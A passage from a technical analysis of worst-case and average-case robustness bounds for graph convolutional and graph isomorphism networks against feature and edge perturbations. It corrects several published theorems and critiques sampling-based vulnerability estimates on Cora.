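The walks must have length $L$. We can check this with a one-layer network, for which the printed formula uses walks of length 0. The only such walk from a node stays there, with weight 1, so the formula limits the change to $\epsilon$ times the norm of the weights. On the three-node path with layer weight 1 and positive features, raising every feature by 0.1 changes the middle node by $0.1 \times (0.408 + 0.333 + 0.408) = 0.115$, which is more than the formula's limit of 0.1.

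The two-layer example leads to the same conclusion:

| | End nodes | Middle node |
|---|---|---|
| Walk sum, one step | 0.908 | 1.150 |
| Walk sum, two steps | 0.924 | 1.125 |
| Limit with walks of length 1 | 0.109 | 0.138 |
| Limit with walks of length 2 | 0.111 | 0.135 |
| Change when every feature rises by 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.135 |

The shorter walks give a limit that the attack exceeds at the end nodes, and a valid but slightly too high limit at the middle node. The error may come from counting nodes instead of steps, because a walk of $L$ steps has $L-1$ nodes between its start and its end.

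Research on over-squashing, the failure of information from distant nodes to reach a prediction, supports the count of $L$. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) proves that after $m$ layers, one node's sensitivity to another's features is at most a factor that depends on the weights times an entry in the $m$-th power of the message-passing matrix. The result covers both GCNs and GINs. *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (2023) proves a similar result by induction, with each layer adding one power. Low sensitivity is a problem in this research because a GCN that barely responds to its features can't learn much from them, though it is also hard to attack through them.

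### What makes a walk sum large

Walk sums do not depend on the number of edges alone, although Abbahaddou and colleagues expected them to be lower in sparse graphs, which would make GCNs on such graphs more robust. If every node has the same degree $d$, each row of $\hat{A}$ contains $d$ entries of $1/d$, so every walk sum is exactly 1. This holds for both a ring, where each node has two neighbours, and a graph in which every node is linked to every other.

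Unequal degrees can affect the walk sum more. The walk sum of node $v$ is at most $\sqrt{d_v/d_{\min}}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the lowest degree in the graph, because multiplying by $\hat{A}$ leaves the vector with entries $\sqrt{d_u}$ unchanged. For a hub with $d_v = 100$ in a graph where $d_{\min} = 2$, this limit is 7.1. The limit is the same at any depth, so if the bound explodes in a deep GCN, the weights are the cause. On the three-node path, the walk sums converge to 0.921 and 1.128 as the number of layers grows.

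The walk sum assumes that the attacker can change every node by $\epsilon$. If the attacker controls only some nodes, the sum includes only the entries for those nodes. An attacker who controls just one end of the path can move the middle node by at most $0.1 \times 1.2 \times 0.340 = 0.041$.

The bound is also lower when the nodes share a budget. If $\epsilon$ restricts the Frobenius norm of the whole change to the features, changing one node leaves less of the budget for the others, and the bound uses the row's Euclidean length instead of its sum. For the middle node that length is 0.655, and the bound falls from 0.135 to 0.079. With one feature per node, the Frobenius and spectral norms are the same, so the bound in this example is also 0.079 for a spectral budget of 0.1.

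### Computing the bound

The computation has three steps:

1. Find the spectral norm of each weight matrix and multiply the norms together.
2. Start with a column of $n$ ones and multiply it by $\hat{A}$ a total of $L$ times. The result contains the walk sums of all the nodes.
3. Multiply each walk sum by the product of the norms and by $\epsilon$.

The second step does not require computing $\hat{A}^L$, which has far fewer zeros than $\hat{A}$. For Cora, $\hat{A}$ has one nonzero entry per self-loop and two per citation link, or $2{,}708 + 2 \times 5{,}429 = 13{,}566$. A two-layer network therefore needs about 27,000 multiplications to find every walk sum.

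The weight matrices are also small. With the hidden width of 16 that Ennadir and colleagues used on Cora, the first matrix is $1{,}433 \times 16$. Its spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, a $16 \times 16$ matrix that takes about 367,000 multiplications to build.

For wide layers, researchers usually prefer power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W$ and $W^\top$, rescaling it each time, until it lines up with the direction that $W$ stretches most. According to *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), each round takes on the order of $n^2$ operations for an $n \times n$ matrix, compared with $n^3$ for computing the norm directly, and earlier work found five rounds accurate enough. But power iteration approaches the norm from below, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023)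 warns that the intermediate values may not be upper bounds.

This matters if the bound is supposed to be proven. If each of two norms comes out 1% too low, the bound is 2% too low, and an attack could exceed it. Computing the full set of singular values is safer. The Frobenius norm is another option because it is never below the spectral norm, but for a matrix with 16 columns it can be up to four times as large.

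### Why the bound can be far too high

Keep the three-node path and the budget of 0.1, but give the hidden layer two columns and use the weights

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer computes the same number twice and the second subtracts one copy from the other, so the output is always zero and no attack can change it. But each matrix has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound for the middle node is still $0.1 \times 2 \times 1.125 = 0.225$.

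The product of norms assumes that each matrix receives its input in the direction it stretches most. Here, the first matrix always moves both columns together, while the second responds only to a difference between them. The matrices in a real network are usually less misaligned than this, but they are seldom perfectly aligned, and the error can build up with depth. If each layer's factor is twice as large as necessary, the bound for five layers is 32 times too high.

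Activations are another source of looseness. A ReLU whose input is negative both with and without the attack outputs zero in both cases, so it blocks the change. The product of norms does not account for this. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this bound would be the same for any 1-Lipschitz activation. The paper describes it as probably the most popular bound for large networks, but potentially very conservative.

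The derivation also lets the attacker move each row in any direction. On Cora the features are zeros and ones, so an attacker can only add or remove words, and the most damaging direction may not be available.

Some of this looseness is avoidable. Kenlay and colleagues also analyse a simplified GCN without activations between its layers, in which all the weight matrices merge into one. In the example above, the merged matrix is zero and so is the bound. Merging the matrices is not valid in general when there are ReLUs between the layers.

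The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, even with two layers. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* covers methods more precise than the product of norms, including convex relaxations and mixed-integer programs.

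### The bound for structural attacks

Now let the attacker change the edges and leave the features alone. Write $\hat{A}'$ for the normalised adjacency matrix after the attack and suppose that $\lVert \hat{A}' - \hat{A}\rVert_2 \leq \epsilon$. Let $D_\ell$ be the Frobenius norm of the change in the whole table $H^{(\ell)}$, so that $D_0 = 0$. The change now has two sources at each layer. The original rows pass through an altered graph, and the rows that earlier layers have already changed pass through it too:

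$$D_\ell \leq \lVert W^{(\ell)}\rVert_2\Big(\epsilon\,\lVert H^{(\ell-1)}\rVert_F + D_{\ell-1}\Big).$$

The term $D_{\ell-1}$ has no extra factor because the spectral norm of a normalised adjacency matrix is exactly 1. For the same reason, $\lVert H^{(\ell-1)}\rVert_F$ is at most $\lVert X\rVert_F$ times the norms of the first $\ell-1$ weight matrices. Each layer therefore adds one equal share to the final bound:

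$$D_L \leq L\,\epsilon\,\lVert X\rVert_F\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(\ell)}\rVert_2.$$

Kenlay and colleagues proved this in 2020 for ReLU networks. Ennadir and colleagues include the two-layer case, with its factor of 2, in their proof about noisy networks.

Both Ennadir and colleagues and Abbahaddou and colleagues use the spectral norm for the features and hidden layers as well, which leaves a gap in their proofs. ReLU works on each entry separately and can make a matrix's spectral norm larger. It turns

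$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the spectral norm rises from 1.41 to 1.62. The Frobenius norm can't grow in this way, because it depends only on the sizes of the entries.

The bound on $\lVert H^{(\ell-1)}\rVert_F$ also requires an activation that maps zero to zero, and no biases. The sigmoid function maps zero to 0.5, so a network whose first weight matrix is zero would still send 0.5 from every node into the next layer. The output could then depend on the edges even though the product of the norms is zero. To avoid this problem, one can run the network on the original graph, measure $\lVert H^{(\ell-1)}\rVert_F$ at each layer, and use the measured values in the first inequality. The measured values often give a tighter bound too, because they account for the ReLUs that output zero.

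The factor $\lVert X\rVert_F$ grows with the graph, and Abbahaddou and colleagues infer from their own version of the bound that larger graphs are less robust because they offer more targets. But $D_L$ also combines the changes at all the nodes. If every node's feature vector has length 1, then $\lVert X\rVert_F = \sqrt{n}$, and dividing both sides by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a bound on the root-mean-square change per node that does not depend on $n$. The bound for any single node still increases with $n$, because it must allow for all the change occurring at that node.

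### Comparison with the published theorem

Write $\Pi$ for the product of the weight norms. Theorem 4.2 of Abbahaddou and colleagues gives the limit

$$\Pi\,\lVert X\rVert\,\epsilon\,(1 + L\,\Pi),$$

which they then divide by a threshold to obtain a bound on a probability. The bound derived above has $L$ in place of $1 + L\,\Pi$. For two layers with norms of 3 and 2, $\Pi = 6$, so the derived bound is $12\,\epsilon\lVert X\rVert$ and the published one is $78\,\epsilon\lVert X\rVert$, which is 6.5 times as large. The extra $\Pi$ appears because the published proof multiplies by the weight norms twice.

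The published proof also assumes that the norms of the weight matrices after the first are at least 1, but the theorem omits this condition. Without it, the formula can be too low. For example, deleting one edge from the three-node path gives $\hat{A}' - \hat{A}$ a spectral norm of 0.778. With two scalar weights of 0.1 and no activations, the output changes by $0.00816\,\lVert X\rVert$ for the worst choice of features, but the published formula gives only $0.00793\,\lVert X\rVert$. The derived bound is $0.0156\,\lVert X\rVert$ and does not require the assumption.

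Even the derived bound is often loose. With the weights 1.5 and 0.8 and all features equal to 1, deleting one edge of the path changes the output by 0.198 in the Frobenius norm, while the bound is 3.23. The gap is large mainly because the features are identical. A GCN smooths its input, so removing an edge makes little difference when neighbouring nodes have the same value, but the bound has to hold for any features of the same total size.

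The structural bound also becomes vacuous when $\epsilon$ is large. Neither the original output nor the attacked one can have a norm above $\Pi\,\lVert X\rVert_F$, so the two can never be more than $2\,\Pi\,\lVert X\rVert_F$ apart. The structural bound improves on this limit only if $L\epsilon < 2$, which means $\epsilon < 1$ in a two-layer network.

### What a spectral budget measures

A budget on the raw adjacency matrix $A$ mainly limits how many edges the attacker can change at each node. Deletions count the same as additions. Removing any number of edges that share no nodes changes $A$ by only 1 in spectral norm, because the change splits into separate pairs of nodes and stretches no vector. If a graph consists entirely of separate connected pairs, a budget of 1 is therefore enough to delete every edge.

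To see why $k$ edges at one node have a norm of $\sqrt{k}$, multiply the change by the vector that has a 1 at the central node and zeros elsewhere. The result has $k$ entries of −1, and its length is $\sqrt{k}$. More generally, if the busiest node gains or loses $k$ edges in total, then

$$\sqrt{k} \leq \lVert \tilde{A} - A\rVert_2 \leq k.$$

A budget of 3 therefore rules out changing more than nine edges at any one node, but it always permits changing up to three at every node. Changing ten edges that share no nodes gives a spectral distance of 1 but an edit distance, the number of edges one must change, of 10. The two distances can therefore differ even when nodes have no features, although Abbahaddou and colleagues write that they agree in that case.

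### From the raw matrix to the normalised one

Both published definitions set the budget on $A$, although Abbahaddou and colleagues mention that another matrix could represent the graph. But their proofs for GCNs use $\epsilon$ to limit the change in $\hat{A}$, which can be very different from the change in $A$. Deleting an edge of the three-node path changes $A$ by 1 and $\hat{A}$ by 0.778. Adding an edge between two nodes with 100 neighbours each also changes $A$ by 1, but changes $\hat{A}$ by only about 0.01 if the neighbours are well connected too.

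Editing any edge changes $A$ by at least 1, so using the raw budget as $\epsilon$ makes the two-layer bound vacuous even if the budget permits only one edit. A useful bound requires working out how much $\hat{A}$ can change.

Kenlay and colleagues do this with the largest row sum of absolute values in $\hat{A}' - \hat{A}$, which is never less than the spectral norm. For the deleted edge on the path it is 0.908, compared with the true 0.778. In their 2020 paper they apply it to rewiring, in which the attacker deletes two edges and reconnects the four endpoints so that every node keeps its degree. If node $u$ takes part in $R_u$ rewirings, then

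$$\lVert \hat{A}' - \hat{A}\rVert_2 \leq \max_u \frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(\delta_u+1)}},$$

where $d_u$ is the number of neighbours, this time without the self-loop, and $\delta_u$ is the smallest such number among the nodes that $u$ loses or gains as neighbours. One rewiring among nodes with nine neighbours each changes $\hat{A}$ by at most 0.2. Among nodes with one neighbour each the limit is 1, and the two-layer bound is vacuous again.

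Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, extended the method to arbitrary additions and deletions, for the normalised matrix without self-loops. They tested it on random graphs of 100 nodes, editing a number of edges equal to 10% of the total. The largest row sum tracked the spectral norm reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.90. Their formula in terms of degrees was looser, especially on graphs with a few large hubs and many poorly connected nodes. It also requires that no node's degree double, and some test runs broke this condition. A gradient-based attack tended to pick nodes with few neighbours and to place its edits next to each other, and the formula gives high values for such changes.

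*ASEHybrid* (Manir and Oates, 2026) gives a simpler conversion. If the degrees in a graph are not too unequal, $K$ edits change $\hat{A}$ by at most a constant times $K/d_{\min}$. This bound is useful when every node is well connected, but a single node with few neighbors raises it for the whole graph.

*Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, which concerns systemic risk, instead assumes that, for graphs with weighted edges, the matrix used for combining neighbours changes by at most a constant $c$ times the change in the weights. For networks that average over neighbours, the paper establishes such a constant only when the set of edges is fixed. This covers an attacker who changes the weights of existing edges, but not one who adds or removes edges.

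### Bounds for graph isomorphism networks

A GIN adds up a node's row and its neighbours' rows without normalising, and then applies a small neural network. Abbahaddou and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 limits the effect of a feature attack on a GIN to

$$\Pi\,(B\,L\,\Delta + \epsilon),$$

again before they divide by a threshold. Here $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node, $B$ is a limit on the size of the features, and $\Pi$ is the product of the weight norms.

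When $\epsilon = 0$, the attacker cannot change anything, but the formula still gives $\Pi B L \Delta$, which is 9.6 for the three-node path with weights 1.5 and 0.8 and $B = 2$. The error occurs because the proof uses $B$, the limit on a row's size, for every neighbour, when it should add up how far each neighbour's row has moved. This adds a fixed amount to the bound at each layer, however small the attack.

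The formula can also be too low, because the proof takes $B$ as the largest size at any layer, whereas the theorem defines it from the input alone. For example, if both weights are 1, the activations are removed, and all three features change from −1 to 1, the middle node's output goes from −7 to 7, a change of 14. With $B = 2$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the theorem's bound is only 10.

A sound bound follows from the same argument as for a GCN, with $A + I$ in place of $\hat{A}$, where $I$ is the matrix that adds the self-loops:

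$$\delta_v^{(L)} \leq \epsilon\;\Pi\;\sum_u\big((A+I)^L\big)_{vu}.$$

If the small network at each layer has several weight matrices, $\Pi$ includes the spectral norms of all of them. The bound is zero when $\epsilon$ is zero. On the path, the two-step walk sums are 5, 7 and 5, so with the weights 1.5 and 0.8 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the middle node moves by at most 0.84. It can move by this full amount when the features are positive, as was also true for the GCN, where the bound was 0.135.

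Without normalisation, dense graphs have larger walk sums, up to $(\Delta+1)^L$. If every node has 100 neighbours, the two-layer walk sum is 10,201 for a GIN and 1 for a GCN.

Ennadir and colleagues give a two-layer feature bound for GINs that correctly goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does, but it includes the norm of the adjacency matrix only once. Each layer multiplies by $A + I$, so the norm should appear squared. On the path graph, $A + I$ has a spectral norm of 2.41, so two layers multiply a change in the direction it stretches most by 5.83.

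Their structural argument for GINs does have the right number of factors. Let $a$ be the spectral norm of $A + I$. With the Frobenius norm for the features, the two-layer bound is $\Pi\,\lVert X\rVert_F\,\epsilon\,(2a + \epsilon)$, and for $L$ layers the same steps lead to

$$D_L \leq \Pi\,\lVert X\rVert_F\,\big((a+\epsilon)^L - a^L\big).$$

A GIN uses $A$ directly, so $\epsilon$ can be the budget on the raw matrix without conversion. With all features equal to 1 and weights of 1.5 and 0.8, deleting one edge of the path changes the output by 6.12, and the bound is 12.1. Relative to the change, this is much tighter than the GCN's bound of 3.23 for a change of 0.198, although the GIN's output changes about 30 times as much.

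## What the bound guarantees about average and worst-case attacks

The bounds in the last section limit how far a GNN's output can move. A practitioner also needs to know whether that limit holds against an attacker who searches for the most harmful change, and whether it guarantees anything about the predicted classes. The paper presenting the bounds proves them for average risk and then argues that they also cover the worst case. That argument is wrong, but the bounds do cover the worst case, for a different reason.

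### The argument from average to worst case

Ennadir and colleagues claim in Proposition 2 of their 2024 paper that a model that is $(\epsilon, \gamma)$-robust on average is also $(\epsilon, \gamma)$-robust in the worst case. In their proof, they collect the worst changes within the budget into a set $\mathcal{S}_\epsilon$, which is a subset of $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon$, the set of all allowed changes. From this they infer that the expected harm over $\mathcal{S}_\epsilon$ is no greater than over $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon$.

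That inference is wrong. The worst changes are a subset of all changes, but their average harm is at least as high as the average over all changes, just as the five tallest people in a room have a higher average height than the room as a whole.

Suppose the budget allows 100 equally likely changes to a graph. One causes a harm of 1 and the other 99 cause none, so the average risk is 0.01 and the worst-case risk is 1. The model is therefore $(\epsilon, 0.01)$-robust on average, but in the worst case it isn't $(\epsilon, \gamma)$-robust for any $\gamma$ below 1.

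Abbahaddou and colleagues make the same claim in their Lemma 3.2, and Abbahaddou's thesis repeats it with the same proof. They define a model's vulnerability as a probability instead of a mean, namely the chance that a random change within the budget moves the output by more than a threshold $\sigma$. A probability does fall when the event is restricted to a smaller set, so their inequality is true if it refers to the chance that a random change is both one of the worst and harmful. In the example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, that chance is 0.01. But an attacker who searches picks the harmful change instead of drawing one at random, and so succeeds every time.

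Abbahaddou and colleagues add that adjusting $\sigma$ can isolate the worst cases, and raising it does leave only the most harmful changes above the threshold. But those changes are usually rare, so the probability of exceeding the threshold falls as $\sigma$ rises, and the model looks safest when only the worst attacks are counted.

An upper bound on the worst-case risk also bounds the average risk, but not the reverse, because a mean is never above the maximum. In their later paper on initialisation, Ennadir and colleagues define risk by the worst case from the start and argue that a limit on the worst change also limits all the others.

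A low average risk alone guarantees very little about the worst case. If $N$ changes are equally likely, the worst-case harm on a graph is at most $N$ times the average, because the worst change contributes $1/N$ of its harm to the mean. For a single edge flip on Cora, $N$ is 3,665,278, so an average risk of 0.00000027 is compatible with one flip that causes a harm of 1.

### Why the bound still holds in the worst case

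The layer-by-layer derivation never uses an average. It starts with one changed graph, about which it assumes only that the change is within the budget, and limits the distance between the two outputs. Call the resulting number $B(A,X)$. Since the inequality holds for every allowed change, it holds for the most harmful one, and averaging over graphs gives

$$\text{average risk} \;\leq\; \text{worst-case risk} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{(A,X)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[B(A,X)\big].$$

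The same reasoning applies to the theorems of both 2024 papers, once their formulas are corrected as in the last section. Each proof first establishes an inequality for an arbitrary attacked graph, then takes an expectation. Taking a supremum instead would have given a stronger theorem. The same is true of Ennadir and colleagues' bounds for networks with added noise.

$B$ depends on the graph through its walk sums or the size of its features, but the published theorems give a single $\gamma$ as though there were only one graph. Node classification on Cora does involve only one. A molecule classifier receives many, so one must either use the largest $B$ over all possible molecules or average $B$ over $\mathcal{D}$, which usually means estimating the average from a sample. Suppose the output distance lies between 0 and 1, so that any $B$ above 1 can be replaced by 1, and the mean of $B$ over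 188 randomly drawn molecules is 0.30. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worst-case risk is then at most 0.39 with 95% confidence. This limit is statistical because it relies on a sample, although the limit for each molecule is proven.

A bound that holds for every change is also a loose bound on average risk when the average is far below the maximum. In the example with 100 changes, any such bound is at least 1, which is 100 times the average risk.

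The gap is smaller for the three-node path from the last section. Raising every feature by 0.1 changed the middle node's output by 0.135, which equals the bound. If each feature moves by an independent random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the output changes by 0.037 on average, so the bound is about 3.7 times the average change. The average is lower because random changes partly cancel out, whereas the attacker moves every feature in the same direction.

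### From a change in output to a change in prediction

To tell whether a prediction is safe, one has to compare the limit on the output distance with how close the prediction is to changing.

The last layer gives each node a score for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Let $m_v$ be node $v$'s margin, its lead over the runner-up, and let $\delta_v$ be the Euclidean distance that the attack moves the node's row of scores. The prediction can't change if

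$$\delta_v < \frac{m_v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the smallest change to the row of scores that closes the gap between the top two. The attacker lowers the top score by $m_v/2$, raises the runner-up by $m_v/2$, and leaves the other scores alone, which moves the row by $\sqrt{(m_v/2)^2 + (m_v/2)^2} = m_v/\sqrt{2}$. For any other class to overtake the top one, the row must move at least as far, because that class trails by at least as much.

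For example, if a node's row of scores is 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, its margin is 0.8, and no change to that row smaller than 0.566 can alter its prediction. An attacker who can move the row by 0.566 in any direction can make the top two scores equal at 1.6.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses a margin and a Lipschitz constant in this way to certify a neural network's predictions. It calls the region around an input in which the prediction provably stays the same a guarded area. For a feature attack on a GCN, the constant is the product of the weight norms, $\Pi$, times the node's walk sum, $w_v$. The prediction is safe for every budget

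$$\epsilon < \frac{m_v}{\sqrt{2}\,\Pi\,w_v}.$$

With $\Pi = 1.2$, a walk sum of 1.125 and a margin of 0.8, this covers every budget below 0.419.

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to Euclidean distance. If the bound limits each score separately, each score's change must be below $m_v/2$, while if it limits the sum of the absolute changes, that sum must be below $m_v$.

The rule works better on the scores than on the probabilities that softmax computes from them. For the scores above, the probabilities are 0.613, 0.275 and 0.112, so the lead is 0.337. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it at least halves any change in the scores. A score change is therefore safe if it is below $2 \times 0.337/\sqrt{2} = 0.477$, which is less than the 0.566 from the scores themselves. Probabilities never give a better result, because the lead in probability is at most half the lead in score.

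Treating the last layer separately often allows a larger certified budget. If that layer has no activation, the difference between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ depends on its weights only through $w_i - w_j$, the difference between the two columns of $W^{(L)}$. The length of $w_i - w_j$ can then replace $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert W^{(L)}\rVert_2$, which is never smaller. For example, if two classes have the columns $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, the factor falls from 2 to 0.2, so the certified budget is ten times as large. With more than two classes, one must check every other class, not just the runner-up, because a class with a lower score may have a column that differs more from the predicted class's column and may therefore limit the budget.

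A node that satisfies the rule has a certificate that no allowed change alters its prediction. A node that fails the rule may still be safe, because $\delta_v$ is only an upper limit and the attacker may be unable to move the scores in the direction that closes the gap.

For structural attacks, certifying a single node requires allowing for the whole change in the table of scores to occur at that node. Certifying a share of the nodes requires allowing for less change per node, because the attacker can't apply the whole change to every node at once.

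### The threshold and Markov's inequality

Abbahaddou and colleagues bound a probability, not an expected distance, so their $\gamma$ isn't comparable with the one in Ennadir and colleagues' papers. Their vulnerability on a single graph is

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[d_{\mathcal{Y}}\big(f(\tilde{A},\tilde{X}), f(A,X)\big) > \sigma\Big],$$

where $(\tilde{A},\tilde{X})$ is a random change within the budget. With several graphs, the graph is random too.

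They describe $\sigma$ in node classification as the minimum number of nodes an attacker must affect for the attack to count. This would be correct if the output distance counted changed predictions, but it is a norm of the change in the output, which has no fixed relation to that count. A node with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 reaches a tie after a change of 0.014, while another can go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, a change of 0.55, and keep its class.

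Markov's inequality converts the layer-by-layer bound into a probability. If a quantity is never negative and has mean $\mu$, the chance that it exceeds $\sigma$ is at most $\mu/\sigma$. Otherwise the cases above $\sigma$ alone would push the mean above $\mu$. The change in the output has a mean of at most $B$, so the probability that it exceeds $\sigma$ is at most $B/\sigma$. This is why the theorems all divide by $\sigma$.

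On a single graph, this step adds nothing. $B$ limits every change and not just the mean, which leaves two cases:

- If $B \leq \sigma$, no allowed change can exceed the threshold and the probability is exactly 0. The formula gives $B/\sigma$, which is higher.
- If $B > \sigma$, the formula gives a number above 1, which is vacuous for a probability.

The three-node path, with its bound of 0.135 for the middle node, shows both cases:

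| Threshold σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random changes that exceed σ | 29% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Can an attacker exceed σ? | Yes | Yes | No |
| True mean change divided by σ | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Bound divided by σ | 2.70 | 1.35 | 0.90 |

If $B = 0.135$, every attack within the budget stays below the threshold $\sigma = 0.15$. Markov's inequality gives only the much weaker guarantee that at most 90% of random changes exceed it.

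Markov's inequality would be useful if the mean had a proven limit well below $B$. With such a limit, it would give a valid, nonvacuous bound of 0.37 at $\sigma = 0.10$ (third row of the table), although the true share is 2%. The published proofs do not provide such a limit because they bound the mean by the maximum.

With many graphs, the formula can give a valid limit below 1 even though $B$ exceeds $\sigma$ on some of them, but counting those graphs gives a tighter limit. Suppose a model receives four graphs equally often, with bounds of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and let $\sigma = 0.5$. The mean bound is 0.3, so Markov's inequality gives 0.6. But only one graph in four has a bound above 0.5, so an attacker can exceed the threshold on at most 25% of inputs. Counting is never worse, because the share of graphs with $B > \sigma$ is at most the mean of $B$ divided by $\sigma$. The counting limit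 also applies to a worst-case attacker.

### Estimating average risk by random sampling

One can estimate average risk without a bound by trying random changes. Abbahaddou and colleagues propose an estimator that works for any GNN, including those without a known bound. For each graph in the dataset, it draws random changes within the budget, runs the network on each changed graph and records the share of changes that move the output by more than $\sigma$. The estimate is the mean of these shares over all the graphs.

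For feature attacks, they limit how far each node's feature vector may move, and they build a random change in three stages:

1. Draw the size $r$ of the largest change to any node from the density $K r^{K-1}/\epsilon^K$ on the interval from 0 to $\epsilon$, where $K$ is the number of features per node. Assign this size to one node.
2. Draw a size between 0 and $r$ for each of the other nodes from a density of the same form.
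3. Divide each node's change among its $K$ features at random, and give each feature a random sign.

The power $K-1$ arises because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. With Cora's 1,433 features, the mean size of a random change is 99.93% of the budget, so a random change is nearly always about as large as the budget allows.

The procedure is meant to produce uniform samples but doesn't quite do so. The formula for $r$ ignores the number of nodes, but the largest of many random sizes tends to be larger than any particular one. On the three-node path with a budget of 0.1, the formula gives a mean of 0.05 for the largest change, and the correct value is 0.075. On Cora the difference is negligible because all the sizes are close to the budget. The third stage is uniform when the size of a change is the sum of its absolute entries, but not for the Euclidean distance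 used in the main experiments. With that distance, it draws changes concentrated on a few features too rarely. A simpler method avoids both problems by treating every node independently, drawing the size of its change from the density in the first stage and getting the direction by rescaling a vector of independent Gaussian numbers.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of samples and not on the size of the graph. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of independent samples that gives an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence is

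$$\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400.$$

At a thousand runs per second, this takes under 20 seconds.

For a model that receives many graphs, each independent sample needs its own randomly drawn graph. Trying 100 changes on each of MUTAG's 188 molecules takes 18,800 runs, but the estimate can still be off by about ten percentage points, rather than one, because it rests on only 188 molecules.

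Abbahaddou and colleagues used 100 samples per graph, for which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 13.6 points on a single graph such as Cora. They repeated the estimate ten times on Cora for each of several sample sizes and found that the variance hardly changed beyond 40 samples. The variance of a mean of independent samples should keep falling as samples are added, unless it is already close to zero. It may be close to zero here because random changes to so many features all have nearly the same effect, so almost every sample falls on the same side of the threshold. In that case, stable estimates would not be evidence that the samples included the harmful changes.

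### What random samples miss

No comparable guarantee exists for the worst case. The most harmful sampled change gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, as any attack does, but a change that was not sampled may be more harmful.

Suppose that exactly one of Cora's 3,665,278 possible edge flips is harmful. A test with 18,400 random flips has a 99.5% chance of missing it, in which case the estimated average risk is zero, very close to the true average. If none of the sampled flips is harmful, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.016% of all flips are. That still leaves room for almost 600 harmful flips, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

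Feature attacks have the same problem in a different form. Abbahaddou and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to have at most a probability $\alpha$ of missing a given ball of radius $r$ inside the budget:

$$\frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln\big(1 - (r/\epsilon)^K\big)}.$$

They present this as guidance on how many samples to draw, but with Cora's 1,433 features the number is usually too large to be practical. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and a ball with half the radius of the budget, the formula gives about $7 \times 10^{431}$ samples. Even a ball with 99% of the radius requires 5.4 million. The 100 samples used in the experiments are enough only for balls with more than 99.7% of the radius. These figures are for the features of one node, and an attack on all of Cora can change 2,708 times as many features.

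Random changes also have little effect for their size. If a score responds linearly to one node's features, an attacker gets the largest effect by changing the features in the direction to which the score is most sensitive. A random direction in 1,433 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to that direction, so a random change of the same length typically has about $1/\sqrt{1433}$, or one thirty-eighth, of the effect. A model can therefore be very robust to random changes and still be easy to attack.

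Gradient-based attacks avoid this by searching for the sensitive direction, so they usually give much higher lower bounds than random sampling with the same number of runs. Their results still don't prove that they have found the maximum.

### The tightness experiment on Cora

Abbahaddou and colleagues also used their estimator to test whether their upper bound is tight. For a GCN on Cora with a budget of 0.1, they estimated the vulnerability from 100 samples at various values of $\sigma$ and compared each estimate with the bound $B/\sigma$. They concluded that the results "affirm the tightness" of the bound.

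The comparison can't support this conclusion. When $\sigma$ is below $B$, the formula gives a number above 1. When $\sigma$ is at least $B$, the true probability is 0 and the formula is positive. The two numbers are therefore close mainly when $\sigma$ is much larger than $B$, because dividing by a large number brings the formula near zero. This would happen however loose $B$ was.

The range of thresholds makes this more likely. The values of $\sigma$ go up to $2\sqrt{N}$, or about 104 for Cora, where $N$ is the number of nodes. If $B$ were 1, for example, $B/\sigma$ would be below 0.1 over more than 90% of that range, and a plot would show two curves close to zero. It would show this even if the largest possible change were only 0.01, making $B$ a hundred times too high. If the outputs are class probabilities, the distance can't exceed $\sqrt{2N}$, or about 74 for Cora, so above that threshold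 the vulnerability is zero for any model and any attack.

The norms also differ. The formula limits the largest sum of absolute changes at any one node, whereas the paper derives the range $2\sqrt{N}$ for the spectral norm of the change in the whole output. On Cora the spectral norm can be up to 52 times as large. If the estimates use the spectral norm, as the choice of range suggests, $B$ is not an upper bound on the distance the experiment measures.

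Comparing $B$ directly with the size of the output change would be a better test. If the average change were close to $B$, the bound would be tight for the worst case, which lies between the two. But a large gap wouldn't show that the bound is loose, because random changes are much weaker than the worst one. The most informative comparison is with the strongest attack available. An attack that achieves 80% of $B$ would show that the bound is at most 25% too high. If the best attack achieves only 1%, either the bound is loose or the attack is poor, and the experiment alone isn't enough to determine which.

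### Measures between average and worst case

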